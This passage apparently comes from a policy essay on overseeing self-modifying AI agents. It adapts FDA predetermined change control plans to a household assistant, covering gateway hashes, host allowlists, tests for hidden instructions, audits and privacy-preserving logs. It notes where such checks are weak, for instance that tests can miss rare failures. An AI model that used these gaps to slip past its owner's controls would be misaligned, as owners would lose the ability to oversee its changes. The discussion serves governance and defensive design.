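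The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes should be few, specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use.

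Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first devices with such a plan. The software helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. A plan for software like this could allow retraining on more scans, as long as nurses in a specified test got usable pictures at least as often as before. It couldn't allow the software to start diagnosing heart disease.

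The authors of such a plan know roughly what will change. Nobody can list every tool that an agent might write, but a plan could limit what the tools are able to do. For the household assistant, it might set these conditions:

- The hash of the gateway's code and rules stays the same.
- New tools can read the mail and calendar but contact only the hosts on a list.
- The assistant still passes tests for unapproved mail and hidden instructions after each change.
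- The owner arranges a full audit after every twenty changes.

The assistant could then write any mail-sorting tool within those limits. The first two conditions would hold reliably if software outside the agent enforced them. The third would give weaker assurance, because the tests could miss a rare failure. An owner who wanted the assistant to make phone calls would need a new plan, as would most owners who wanted features nobody had foreseen. Advance approval therefore suits an agent that keeps improving at the same job better than it suits NanoClaw's open-ended customisation.

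Separate plans can also conflict. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update to the scoring system follows its plan and makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tuned to the old scores and may now work less well, even though nobody changed it. An assistant that passes messages to another household's assistant could cause similar problems while following its own plan.

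The breadth of the plan also affects who is responsible. As Schnurr points out, providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. If the upstream developer of a high-risk agent plans for owners to add certain tools, adding one isn't a substantial modification, and the developer remains the provider. If the plan is narrow, the same addition may make the owner the provider. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow plan, although it can usually test changes better than an owner.

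### The case against heavy records

Detailed records take time to read. If a household assistant made five material changes a week and the owner spent five minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take nearly 22 hours a year. Software can produce the log automatically, but an owner who approves emails without reading them is unlikely to study it. The EU has had a similar problem on a larger scale, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 acknowledges that delays in preparing standards and assessment bodies made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected.

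The records can also expose private information, such as an illness, a child's school or the dates of a holiday. The owner could publish only hashes, but outsiders can guess short entries. For example, an approval setting that is either on or off has two possible hashes, and anyone can calculate both. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. Someone still has to keep the original entries and random numbers for an investigator, which creates another collection of private data to protect.

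Companies may object that a detailed description would reveal how their harness works. Gertler and colleagues would let them keep source code and private prompts out of the public version, as long as authorised examiners could see the originals, and would let them describe a proprietary harness in general terms and state what they had withheld. A general description may be enough to interpret a benchmark score, but an investigator needs to know whether a particular approval requirement was on at a particular time. The AI Act also protects trade secrets when an original provider hands over information, so a company that becomes responsible for a fork may not receive everything it wants.

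A family could keep a much smaller record than an employer that ranks applicants. The gateway could log every change to the approval rule and every message it released, and send the log's latest hash to the owner's phone. An investigator could then usually determine how an unapproved email got through. The log would contain none of the assistant's memory, and the owner would need to read it only when something went wrong.
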